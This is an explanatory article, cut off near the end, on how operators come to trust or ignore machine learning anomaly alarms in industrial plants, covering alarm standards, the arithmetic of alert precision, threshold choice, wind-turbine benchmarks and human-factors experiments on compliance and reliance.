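# How operators come to trust or ignore machine learning alarms in industrial plants

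## Plant alarms and what machine learning adds

Operators run power stations, refineries and chemical plants from control rooms, where automatic systems do most of the regulating and people deal with what goes wrong. A conventional alarm sounds when a reading from a single sensor crosses a fixed limit. Some plants now add software that learns from past data what healthy operation looks like and warns staff when readings depart from it. These warnings can arrive hours or days before a conventional alarm would, but they are much harder to check, so people may start to ignore them or follow them without question. Their response depends on how often the warnings are right, how many arrive, who receives them and what information comes with them.

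### The operator and the conventional alarm

Control room operators watch the process on screens, change settings, talk to colleagues out on the plant and handle alarms. One or two operators often run an entire plant and may sit at the screens for up to 12 hours at a time, according to *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article from the human factors consultancy Human Reliability. Operators cannot follow every reading, so they need alarms to draw their attention to the ones they aren't watching.

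Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, describes older plants where larger crews stood near the equipment, read gauges and adjusted pneumatic controls by hand. Adding an alarm then meant buying a device, wiring it to a lamp panel and keeping spares. Once control systems were computerized, an engineer could add an alarm at hardly any cost, so the number of alarms grew.

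An alarm alerts an operator to an abnormal condition that needs a response. For a conventional alarm, the control system compares one measurement with one fixed limit. Suppose a pump bearing has a temperature sensor and a limit of 90 °C (the numbers for this pump are illustrative). When the reading reaches 90, a tone sounds and a line on the screen flashes. The operator acknowledges the alarm, works out what is wrong and acts. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) places this human response between automatic control, which handles ordinary variation, and the trip, which shuts equipment down without human involvement. An operator who fixes the problem at the alarm stage avoids the trip and the long restart after it. Some alarms have no trip behind them, which makes the operator the last safeguard.

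A useful alarm needs more than a limit. According to the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), the operator has to notice the signal, quickly grasp its cause and seriousness, know what to do next, have time to do it, and be able to tell when things are back to normal. For this reason the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response. Operators may not follow that response, as in a case from 1997 research that Guy retells. A newly trained power station operator got repeated high-temperature alarms from the thrust bearing of a feed pump. The control system held an instruction to stop the pump for exactly this alarm, but the operator sent a colleague to look at it instead. Twenty minutes passed, and the damage came to £250,000.

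Each alarm also has a priority, so that an operator facing several at once knows which to handle first. *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), has a matrix for setting the priority from the size of the hazard and the time left before the consequence.

A fixed limit does not adjust to changing conditions. The Energy Institute gives a worked example of a low-temperature alarm set at 12 °C on a process column. The instrument is exposed to the weather, so the alarm comes on when it is cold and would stay on if staff did not override it. The operating procedure requires them to run the process below 12 °C anyway. A fixed limit can also miss a fault. On a cool night at half load, the pump bearing should be near 58 °C. If it reads 71 °C, something is probably wrong with it, but no alarm sounds because the limit is 90 °C.

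### The standards

Three documents guide how process plants design and manage alarms. They overlap a good deal because their committees borrowed from one another, but each has a different purpose.

EEMUA's guide, usually known as EEMUA 191, gives advice on designing, buying and improving alarm systems. EEMUA says that users of such systems developed it with input from the HSE. It first appeared in 1999 and reached its fourth edition in 2024. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), or ISA-18.2, is a standard from the International Society of Automation. Its main idea is the alarm lifecycle, which ISA dates to the first edition of 2009. A plant writes down its alarm philosophy, justifies each alarm against it, then designs, operates, maintains, monitors and audits the alarms in a continuing loop. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022),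 or IEC 62682, is the international standard. The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted its first edition from ISA-18.2. IEC 62682 marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", so an auditor has definite requirements to check.

*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the British regulator HSE, treats the British edition of IEC 62682 as good practice at major hazard sites. It allows a plant to count an operator's response to an alarm as part of a safety function if the alarm gets extra documentation, training and testing. According to the Energy Institute, EEMUA 191 advises plants never to claim a failure probability below 0.01 for a function that needs an operator to act on an alarm.

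EEMUA 191 gives little space to machine learning alarms. The 2024 edition is about two hundred pages long and covers neural networks and other "intelligent fault detection" in an appendix of about six pages.

### How a machine learning alarm works

The usual design uses a normal behaviour model, trained on healthy operation to predict what each sensor should read. *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* (2025) describes one such method as widely used. The idea is older than machine learning. Guy's list of alarm types from EEMUA 191 includes the discrepancy alarm, which compares a plant's expected state with its actual state. With machine learning, software learns the expected state from data, whereas an engineer once had to specify it.

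Engineers first collect data from a period of healthy operation and fit the model to it. *Multivariate time-series forecasting of ASTRI-Horn monitoring data* (2026), a study of a telescope whose motor temperatures need monitoring much as a pump's do, used only training data from periods free of anomalies, degradation and failures. The method needs no examples of faults, which is a large part of its appeal because a well-run plant has few. Someone still has to decide which data are healthy. *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* had no purely healthy samples for one of its cases, a bridge, so it treated roughly the first tenth of each record as healthy. If damage is already present in such a period, the model learns it as normal.

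The model then predicts each sensor's reading from the operating conditions and the other sensors. For the pump bearing's temperature, the inputs might be load, air temperature, flow and vibration. They exclude the bearing's own temperature, because the model could otherwise copy it. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) applies the same rule, predicting each sensor's reading from speed, torque and the other four monitored measurements.

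The residual is the observed reading minus the prediction. If the bearing is at 71 °C and the prediction is 58 °C, the residual is +13 °C.

A residual of 13 °C has to be judged against the model's typical error. If that error is 2 °C on healthy data, the residual is 6.5 times the typical error. A scoring rule combines these ratios from all the sensors into one anomaly score, which measures how far current readings depart from the model's predictions. The simplest rule takes the largest ratio, as the diesel researchers did. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) sets out a general scheme for industrial control systems in which the rule can use the whole history of residuals, so a small departure that lasts a week can count as much as a brief spike.

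Last, the software compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher. With a threshold of 4, the pump gives these results:

| Conditions | Bearing reads | Model predicts | Residual | Size relative to usual error | Fixed limit of 90 °C | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool night, half load | 71 °C | 58 °C | +13 °C | 6.5 | Silent | Warning |
| Hot afternoon, full load | 71 °C | 72 °C | −1 °C | 0.5 | Silent | Silent |
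| Hot afternoon, full load | 91 °C | 72 °C | +19 °C | 9.5 | Alarm | Warning |

Setting an alarm threshold means trading false alarms against missed faults, and healthy data can be used to estimate only the false alarms. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* compared each point's score with the 95th percentile of scores on healthy data. Its detector raised an alarm for a group of points only when enough of them exceeded that percentile, with the required number chosen to keep alarms on healthy groups to 5%. Where no number met this rule, the detector could not raise an alarm at all, so it gave no false alarms but missed every fault.

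### What changes for the person

The top row of the table shows the reason to buy such software, which is that staff learn of the bearing problem at 71 °C instead of 90 °C. But the Energy Institute cautions that when an alarm comes too long before action is needed, the operator may accept it, postpone the response and then forget. Guy describes a petrochemical plant where a compressor gave a high axial displacement alarm, meaning that its shaft had shifted lengthwise, six weeks before it tripped and again three days before. The operators accepted the first alarm without reporting it, and nobody reported or investigated the second. The trip cost about £1 million, and a later shutdown for repairs cost £12 million. Those were conventional alarms, but a model that gives weeks of notice can routinely put staff in the same position.

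Most machine learning warnings fit a category that alarm guides already have, the alert. As EEMUA uses the term, an alert may need no immediate action, and ignoring one should never put a demand on a safety system unless an alarm has come first. A model's alert goes to an analyst or operator to investigate, who usually has hours or days to act.

The alert also does not identify the cause. At best it lists the sensors whose readings departed most from prediction, and these may only be showing a symptom. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) describes a substation where heating failed because a pump that charged the storage tank had malfunctioned. A method for ranking the sensors put 55% of the weight on the temperature at the top of the tank, 15% on a control valve's set-point and 12% on a flow. All three were effects of the broken pump. The valve, for example,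 had probably opened abnormally wide because the controller was compensating for a tank that would not heat up. Someone who knew the plant had to work back from these effects to the pump.

If an alarm comes without a named cause, an engineer can write little in advance about how to respond beyond "investigate". That may be enough for an analyst who has time, but it is a poor instruction for an operator in the middle of a disturbance. The Energy Institute points out that having to work out a safe response under stress makes error more likely. A plant would probably also struggle to claim safety credit for a response that nobody has defined.

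Finally, the alert can be wrong for reasons the operator cannot see. With a fixed limit, anyone can check that 91 is more than 90, and a colleague can measure the bearing by hand. The column alarm at 12 °C was useless, but everybody in the control room could see that it went off because it was cold outside. A learned alarm can go wrong in more places. *Where Does Detection Fail?* distinguishes three: the record of what counts as normal, the model that produces the residuals, and the rules for scoring and thresholds. Inputs can also be faulty. If the pump's flow meter drifts, the model may predict too low a temperature, making a healthy bearing look hot. The alarm establishes only that the readings disagree with relationships the model learned earlier. The disagreement may come from the bearing, from another sensor, or from distribution shift, meaning that the plant or its surroundings have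 changed since training.

### Names for errors and for responses

A false alarm signals a fault that is absent. A miss is a fault that raises no alarm. A nuisance alarm, such as the column alarm on a cold day, is technically correct but needs no action or repeats what the operator already knows. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, judging whether an alarm is false by the event and whether it is a nuisance by the information's value to the operator. They tested the idea by muting an alarm when a participant had been looking at the relevant reading just before the alarm went off. The 24 engineering students preferred this to standard alarms, though it did not significantly improve their performance on a second task.

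Machine learning can make it harder to distinguish false alarms from nuisance alarms. Suppose staff run a standby pump for a test, and the training data contained no tests. The model's score rises and triggers an alert. The alert is false if it is meant to indicate a fault, but if it is meant to indicate only unusual behavior, it is correct but useless, and therefore a nuisance. A plant has to decide what an alert means before it can count errors or calculate precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

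Trust is an attitude, a person's belief that the system will do its job. Compliance is the behavior of acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the behavior of leaving the raw data unchecked while the alarm is silent. Dependence covers both compliance and reliance.

An operator can depend on a model she doesn't trust. For example, she might think the bearing model is poor, and say so when asked, but still raise a work order for every alert because site rules require it. She might also look after four other units and have no time to check the bearing's temperature trends when there is no alert. She would then depend on the model almost entirely, but a manager who asked only for her opinion of it would wrongly conclude that she double-checks it.

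## Estimating how often an alarm will be right

A plant can estimate the precision of its alerts from three numbers before any analyst sees an alert. The base rate is the share of all cases the detector judges that are real faults. The detection rate, which machine learning papers call recall, is the share of those faults that raise an alert. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that raise an alert. This last number is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, but a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% can be wrong in 98% of its alerts.

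### The calculation

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f. Faults that raise an alert make up a share b × d of all cases, and healthy machines that raise one make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a company runs 10,000 models, each checking one machine once a day. On a typical day, two machines have a real fault. The models detect 90% of faults and have a false alarm rate of 1% (these numbers are invented). The company then gets an average of 1.8 true alerts a day and about 100 false ones, which is 1% of the 9,998 healthy machines. Precision is 1.8 out of 101.8, a little under 2%, so an analyst has to open about 57 alerts for each real fault found.

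Detecting more faults would hardly improve precision, which would still be only 2% if the models caught every fault. For precision to reach 50%, false alerts have to fall to 1.8 a day, which requires a false alarm rate of about 0.018%, some 55 times lower than before. For 90% precision, the rate would have to be about 0.002%.

The same relation is simpler in odds. The odds that an alert is right equal the odds of a fault beforehand multiplied by d/f. In the example, the odds of a fault are 1 to 4,999 and d/f is 90, so the odds that an alert is right are roughly 1 to 56. A better detector can raise only d/f. The odds of a fault depend on the plant, and they are lower in a well-maintained plant than in a neglected one, so the same detector's alerts are less likely to be right there.

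### Why a good test result says little

Now suppose the vendor tests the same detector on 1,000 faulty cases and 1,000 healthy ones. It catches 900 faults and raises 10 false alarms. Its accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is 94.5%, and its precision is 98.9%. The detector works equally well in the plant, but its precision there is under 2% because far fewer than half the cases are faulty. Accuracy measured in the plant is also a poor guide, because software that never raised an alert would be right in 99.98% of its daily judgements.

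Published precision figures also need correcting for how common faults are in the plant. *Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (2026) covers 17 drills, each judged once in a stable phase and once when badly worn. The detector caught all 17 worn drills and falsely flagged 8 of the 17 stable phases, so 17 of its 25 alarms were right, a precision of 68%. If only one drill in a hundred were worn when checked, the same detector would have a precision of 2%. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports 82% precision and 89% detection on helicopter engines. Its detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then rebuilds them, with large errors when they are unlike its training data. A buyer needs to know what share of the test data was faulty before using the 82% figure.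 If half was faulty, the detector falsely flagged close to 20% of the healthy data.

Measured precision also depends on which hours the test includes. In *Statistical and Neural Network for Real Sensor-Data-Driven Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Applications*, Nasim, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) took 12,188 thermocouple readings from a furnace at Idaho National Laboratory and added artificial spikes to 1% of them. Their autoencoder had a precision of 76% on the whole record and 98.9% without the start-up, which took less than 2% of the time but produced nearly all the false alarms. A plant that starts and stops often would see many more false alarms.

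### Measuring the inputs

Maintenance records give a rough base rate. To estimate the false alarm rate, engineers can run the model silently over a healthy period that it was not trained on and count the alerts. The percentile used to set the threshold is not a reliable estimate of this rate. In *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) used principal component analysis (PCA), which rebuilds each reading from a few common patterns and scores it by how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. They set the threshold so that about 0.5% of healthy readings in a calibration period exceeded it, but in later data from turbines with no fault, an average of 13.5% did. The figure was 0.1% in one wind farm and about 19% in another.

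A low false alarm rate per reading can also become a high rate per day. A turbine that logs every ten minutes produces 144 readings a day. If each reading has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about half of healthy turbines will raise at least one on any given day. This may partly explain why the drill detector, whose threshold was at the 99.5th percentile, flagged nearly half of the healthy phases.

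Confirming a very low false alarm rate takes a lot of data. If a test produces no false alarms in n independent judgements, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.018% therefore takes nearly 17,000 judgements without a false alarm, or 46 years for one model that judges once a day. Pooling thousands of models shortens the wait, but only to the extent that their errors are independent.

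The detection rate is even harder to estimate, because plants have few past faults to test on. *Subtle Process-Anomalies Detection Using Machine-Learning Methods* (Al Rashdan, Griffel and colleagues, 2019) examines a case at Cooper Nuclear Station in the United States, where four fan units cool the space around the reactor vessel. Two failed fifteen days apart in May 2018, and the repairs shut the plant for six days. The fans had no vibration sensors. The researchers, at Idaho National Laboratory, asked whether 36 measurements already on the plant computer, mostly temperatures, could have given warning. They had tens of millions of records but only two mechanical failures.

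The researchers tried three methods and dropped two of them, K-means and an isolation forest. K-means groups similar readings and flags those farthest from the centre of their group. When it flagged the most extreme 1%, 2% or 3% of readings, it detected no failures. At 5%, it caught the first failure one day ahead, along with several false positives. The isolation forest, which flags readings that a few random splits can separate from the rest, either missed the failure or caught it with what the researchers call an "enormous misclassification rate". Such errors are unsurprising from rules that flag a fixed share of the data, because a 5% rule flags 438 hours a year whether or not anything is wrong.

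The third method was a long short-term memory network, a neural network for sequences. The team retrained it with each new day of data and treated the day as anomalous if the network then got worse at predicting the older, normal data. It gave a warning eight days before the first fan failed, but missed the second failure because it had never learned how the plant behaved with three fans running.

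Eight days would have been useful to the station, but the result does not support an estimate of precision. Al Rashdan and colleagues gave no false alarm rate for the third method, and it caught one of two failures, which are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. They also did not investigate the false positives of the two methods they dropped, so some of those may have been real anomalies that nobody had recorded.

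### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold on the anomaly score reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose the company with 10,000 models raises its threshold, which cuts the detection rate from 90% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.02%. It now gets 1.2 true and 2 false alarms a day, a precision of about 38%, but misses 0.8 faults a day instead of 0.2.

The better threshold depends on what the errors cost. The higher one avoids 98 false alerts a day but misses 0.6 more faults, so the lower one is cheaper if a missed fault costs more than about 163 times as much as a false alert. If a false alert takes £200 of an engineer's time, the break-even point is about £33,000 per missed fault. The damaged feed pump that Guy describes cost £250,000. In general, an alert is worth raising when the probability of a fault exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false alert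 and M is the cost of a missed fault. If F is £200 and M is £250,000, this probability is about 1 in 1,250.

So engineers who fear missed faults have a reasonable argument for setting thresholds low, and many do so deliberately. The drill researchers chose a cautious threshold for safety and described the check that follows a warning as risk-free. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study on a standard set of simulated aircraft engine data, aims to detect at least 98% of anomalies when the engine runs under one set of conditions, and leaves experts to review the alerts. The helicopter researchers accept unnecessary inspections in order to catch faults early.

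The argument depends on someone investigating every alert with the same care, whether there are 3 a day or 102. If analysts investigate fewer than two thirds of the 102, the low threshold catches fewer faults than the high threshold would if they investigated all of its alerts. Low precision also makes people less inclined to respond. The cost of a false alert therefore has to include the attention it takes away from true ones, which the £200 for an engineer's time leaves out.

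### Requiring an anomaly to persist

Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed faults but increases the other. Several other measures can remove false alarms while adding fewer missed faults. The simplest is to wait and see whether the anomaly lasts.

Suppose the company alerts only when a machine looks anomalous two days in a row. If false alarms are independent from day to day, a healthy machine has a 1% × 1% = 0.01% chance of triggering an alert, and false alerts drop from 100 a day to one. For faults that last both days, the detection rate falls to 81%, which leaves 1.62 true alerts a day. Precision rises from under 2% to 62%, but alerts come a day later and the company misses nearly twice as many faults.

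If a shifted sensor causes the false alarms, the rule removes almost none of them, because a flow meter that reads low today will read low tomorrow. If all 100 false alerts had lasting causes like this, they would all recur, and precision would fall slightly, to 1.6%. Even a small share of lasting causes keeps precision low. If 10 of the 100 were due to shifted sensors and the rest were independent, about 11 false alerts a day would get through and precision would be 13%.

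Experience from wind farms suggests that alarms often have lasting causes. Dienst and Beseler's *Automatic Anomaly Detection in Offshore Wind SCADA Data* describes a system that ran at an 80-turbine park in 2016, with about 750 simple models for each turbine. At any time, 1–2% of the park's roughly 25,000 sensors (250 to 500) were defective, and these defects explained most of the anomalies. The system also found coolant leaks and rotor bearings that were slowly heating up, many of which the operator hadn't known about.

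As with the pump's drifting flow meter, one bad sensor can make healthy parts look faulty. *Sensor-error-robust normal-behavior modeling for wind turbine drive train failure prediction* (Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen, 2026) gives an example in which a gearbox temperature sensor began to read too low, making a healthy bearing elsewhere in the gearbox seem to run hot. Because staff did not notice such sensor faults at once and repairs waited for scheduled maintenance, the faults often lasted for months and sometimes for years, which is too long for any practical persistence rule to filter out.

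Finding the faulty sensor works better. Dienst and Beseler compared each sensor's range and variance with those in the learning period, since a broken sensor's readings tend to be shifted and vary little. They reported a sensor only if enough models pointed to it. Chesterman and colleagues trained their model so that they could switch off a faulty input without retraining. In 12 cases of sensor failure, the model's errors for the remaining sensors were mostly similar to its errors in periods with no sensor fault. But people had to identify the bad sensors first, with help from the wind farms' operators.

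### Comparing similar machines

A cold spell or a storm affects every turbine in a wind farm, but a worn bearing usually affects only one. In *Scalable SCADA-driven failure prediction for offshore wind turbines using autoencoder-based NBM*, Vervlimmeren, Chesterman and colleagues (2025) used this difference to filter anomaly scores from a farm of more than 20 turbines. Their data covered about four years and included eight gearbox failures and five generator failures. An autoencoder produced hourly scores for 16 signals on each turbine.

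The filter summed up each signal's recent scores over windows of 1, 5, 10 and 20 days and measured how far the result lay from the median of the whole farm. The version that worked best kept a score only if this distance was in the top 5% for the farm at that moment. Filtering removed up to 65% of the scores. Before filtering, the researchers had found 30 cases in which a single signal predicted a failure. At least 22 of these predictions stayed as accurate afterwards, and the other eight had already been marginal. Each failure still had at least one signal that predicted it.

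This saves the analysts work, though less than it sounds. The study counts scores and does not report the precision of alerts. If the same filter removed 65% of the company's 102 daily alerts, and every alert it removed was false, precision would rise from under 2% to about 5%.

The method also needs a fleet of machines to compare, so it would not work for a plant's only feed pump. It assumes that most of the machines are healthy. If every turbine had bearings from the same bad batch, the median would shift too, and the filter could discard the evidence. The type of threshold also matters. With a constant threshold instead of the moving one, the filter removed every warning before one of the generator failures.

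### Using physical knowledge

Engineers can often rule out an anomaly because they know how the machine works. Vervlimmeren and colleagues deleted strongly negative component temperatures that were below the surrounding air temperature, and readings of exactly 205 °C, which looked like a default value. They also note that a part running hotter than predicted may be damaged, while one running cooler may only indicate a flaw in the model. A plant could therefore ignore alarms for parts running cooler than predicted. If false alarms are split equally between hotter and cooler parts, this halves them and raises precision in the example from 1.8% to 3.5%. But the rule would hide any fault that lowers the temperature, such as the failed pump that left a district heating tank unheated.

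Muting the detector during start-up is another filter of this type. It would have removed nearly all the false alarms from the autoencoder on the furnace, but the furnace would have had no detector during start-up.

Physical knowledge can also be built into the score itself, but Liu and colleagues got poor results when they tried this. They predicted power output from wind speed, rotor speed and outside air, and temperatures from those three inputs plus power. On turbines held back for testing, the detector raised no false alarms but missed all 18 faults. One possible reason is that the temperature models also used the previous reading of the temperature they were predicting. When a bearing warms slowly, its last reading is already high, so the prediction rises with it and the residual stays small.

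### Requiring two methods to agree

The arithmetic is the same for two methods as for two days. If each method detects 90% of faults with a 1% false alarm rate and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree gives 81% detection and 62% precision, without the delay. Much of this gain disappears if both methods read the same faulty sensor, because they will tend to be wrong together.

Nasim and colleagues combined their autoencoder with a statistical method that removes trends and regular cycles from the data and flags what remains. The combination raised an alarm only when both methods agreed. Alone, the autoencoder found 97% of the artificial spikes and the statistical method found 92%. The paper reports 94% for the combination, but the true figure is at most about 92%, because the combination can't find a spike that either method misses. Most of the spikes it missed were caught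 by the autoencoder but not by the statistical method. The paper doesn't report the combination's precision, so it is unknown whether precision improved enough to justify missing more spikes. Both methods also raised most of their false alarms during start-up, where requiring agreement would remove the fewest.

### The CARE benchmark

Most studies of alarm precision use private data, which makes their results hard to compare. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) provides a shared test for wind turbines, with 95 datasets from 36 turbines in three wind farms. Of the 95 datasets, 44 lead up to a known fault and 51 show normal operation. Each has a year of data for training the detector, followed by 4 to 98 days of data for testing it.

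CARE stands for coverage, accuracy, reliability and earliness, and the score combines one measure of each:

| Part | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Flagging the right ten-minute readings before a fault | 1 |
| Accuracy | Leaving readings unflagged on turbines with no fault | 2 |
| Reliability | Raising alarms for faults and few for normal periods | 1 |
| Earliness | Flagging readings in the first half of the period before a fault | 1 |

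The reliability score counts an alarm only when a counter reaches 72. The counter goes up by one for each anomalous reading and down by one for each normal reading, so this takes at least 12 hours. Coverage and reliability both use a formula in which one false alarm weighs as much as four misses, whereas engineers who set thresholds low do so because they treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. A detector that flags nothing or everything scores zero. In the first results, an autoencoder scored 0.66, random guessing scored 0.5 and an isolation forest did no better than guessing.

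Researchers have since adapted the score to other equipment. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* keeps the heavier weight on false alarms but drops coverage, because nobody knows when most of the faults in its data began.

In August 2026 Liu and colleagues published results on the sixth version of the CARE data. They chose their settings on 23 turbines and tested on the other 13, which had 18 cases with a fault and 19 without. The table gives some of their results. The last two columns are calculated from their counts, the final one on the assumption that only one case in a hundred has a fault.

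| Method | Faults found, of 18 | Normal cases with a false alarm, of 19 | CARE-style score | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 fault in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, original setting | 13 | 17 | 0.25 | 43% | 0.8% |
| Isolation forest, tuned | 12 | 9 | 0.54 | 57% | 1.4% |
| PCA, calibrated on separate data | 5 | 4 | 0.51 | 56% | 1.3% |
| Average of the three largest deviations | 7 | 4 | 0.54 | 64% | 1.8% |
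| Physics-based residuals | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

These figures are rough because there were so few cases. Finding 5 of 18 faults is consistent with a true detection rate between about 10% and 53%. Even so, a precision near 60% in the test is largely due to almost half the cases having a fault. When faults are rare, every method in the table has a precision of 2% or less.

Detectors with similar scores can also behave very differently. The tuned isolation forest and the PCA method score 0.54 and 0.51, a difference well within the margin of error, yet the isolation forest found 12 faults and raised 9 false alarms, while the PCA method found 5 faults and raised 4. A plant where a missed fault is very costly might prefer the isolation forest, and one with a single analyst to check alarms might prefer the PCA method. The overall score also averages over the three wind farms. At one of them, the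 PCA method left 99.9% of normal readings unflagged but found none of the five faults.

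## How people respond to false alarms and missed faults

People often leave alerts uninvestigated, although the case for a low alert threshold assumes that somebody investigates every one. After experiencing false alarms, people tend to respond to true ones more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The effect is easy to produce in the laboratory, but it shrinks a great deal when people can see for themselves whether an alarm is right. A study of working air traffic controllers did not find it.

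### How precision changes the response

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and sounded alarms while they worked. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine students in ten answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which is known as probability matching. The rest answered every alarm or none.

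Matching, or answering the same share of alarms as are true, is an odd strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, but one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When alarms all look alike, the same response is best for all of them, however harmful it is to ignore a true alarm or answer a false one.

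*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were quick when precision was 39% or more, and people were clearly slower at 25%, the lowest level tested. Response speed therefore seems to stay high over a wide range of precision and then drop.

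Schuler's meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) pooled experiments that recorded whether people obeyed an alarm at once or first checked it against other information. As precision rose, people obeyed more alarms without checking (a slope of 0.74) and checked fewer (a slope of −0.52). If these slopes relate proportions to proportions, a rise of ten percentage points in precision goes with about seven more alarms in a hundred obeyed without checking and five fewer checked. So when precision is low, some of what looks like lost compliance in response rates alone is people checking before they act, which is usually what a plant manager wants.

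### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, an engineer at Tel Aviv University, proposed in the early 2000s that false alarms and misses affect different behaviours. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to alarms late or not at all. Misses reduce reliance, so people keep watching the raw data while the alarm is silent and neglect their other work. If Meyer is right, lowering the alarm threshold, which causes more false alarms but fewer misses, makes operators trust each alarm less but lets them safely look away for longer.

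*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects are separate. The 32 students in the study used a joystick to hold a drifting cursor on a target. They also had to judge whether the value on a deliberately hard-to-read gauge had left a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were wrong in 32 of 80 trials. The errors were all false alarms for one of these two groups and all misses for the other.

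Students whose alarm was perfect or only missed faults answered true alarms in about 0.4 seconds. Those with false alarms took 1.7 seconds, nearly twice as long as students without an alarm took to spot the fault themselves. This fits Meyer's split between compliance and reliance, but the tracking results fit it less well. In the seconds before any alarm sounded, the average tracking error was 182 in the group with misses and 243 in the group with false alarms, against roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, but both were evidently looking at the gauge when they could have left it alone, so false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

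Students in the group with false alarms may have glanced at the gauge early simply to prepare for an alarm that was almost certain to come, which would explain the second effect. An alarm sounded in 72 of their 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation, because a head start should have made the answers quicker and they were slower. As other explanations, they suggest that so many alarms were distracting, or that false alarms lower trust in general because people notice them more than misses. An operator waiting for a pump alert that comes twice a year would not check the data early in this way.

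Two other experiments found less spillover. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes how student pilots did a tracking task while watching a display of nearby aircraft. In the first experiment, the alert produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, a lower threshold changed this to 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Compliance fell and tracking improved, as Meyer's split predicts. This design is closer to a plant's choice of threshold than that of Dixon and colleagues, who compared a detector that made only false alarms with one that made only misses. The change was also mild, with precision falling from 78% to 72%.

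In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 50% across three groups, and silence almost always meant that nothing was wrong. When participants had no way to check, none of them acted while the detector was silent, however many false alarms they had heard. There is good evidence that false alarms reduce compliance with alarms, but they probably make people distrust silence only when they are very frequent.

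### The 70% figure

Designers often quote a rule that an automated aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be better than no aid. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) explains how Wickens and Dixon reached it and repeats the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted a standard for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft.

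Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly harmed it and 0 otherwise, though a few scored ±2. They then fitted a line relating the score to how often the aid was right. The line crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

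Rein and colleagues dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison, added three others and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed zero at 65%. This only weakly supports the earlier estimate, because the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without those two studies, the line would not cross zero.

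The 70% figure is also easy to misapply because it refers to accuracy, which counts the times when the aid correctly gives no alert. The company with 10,000 models would easily pass the 70% test, even though fewer than 2% of its alerts are right. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aircraft software. It passed if they counted a large set of aircraft pairs for which it had correctly given no alert, and failed if they counted none of them.

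When they looked for a break-even level of precision, they found no reliable link between precision and benefit. In their data, an aid with 23% precision greatly helped students searching for targets on a screen, while the false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment, with 56% precision, did considerable harm. A plant therefore has no good reason to use 70% precision as a target for its alerts.

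### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

People also underuse aids that perform better than they do. A common explanation is that they weigh their trust in the aid against their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is higher. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who sorted products into intact and faulty by judging the lengths of bars on a screen. An aid recommended an answer each time, and its advice was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half.

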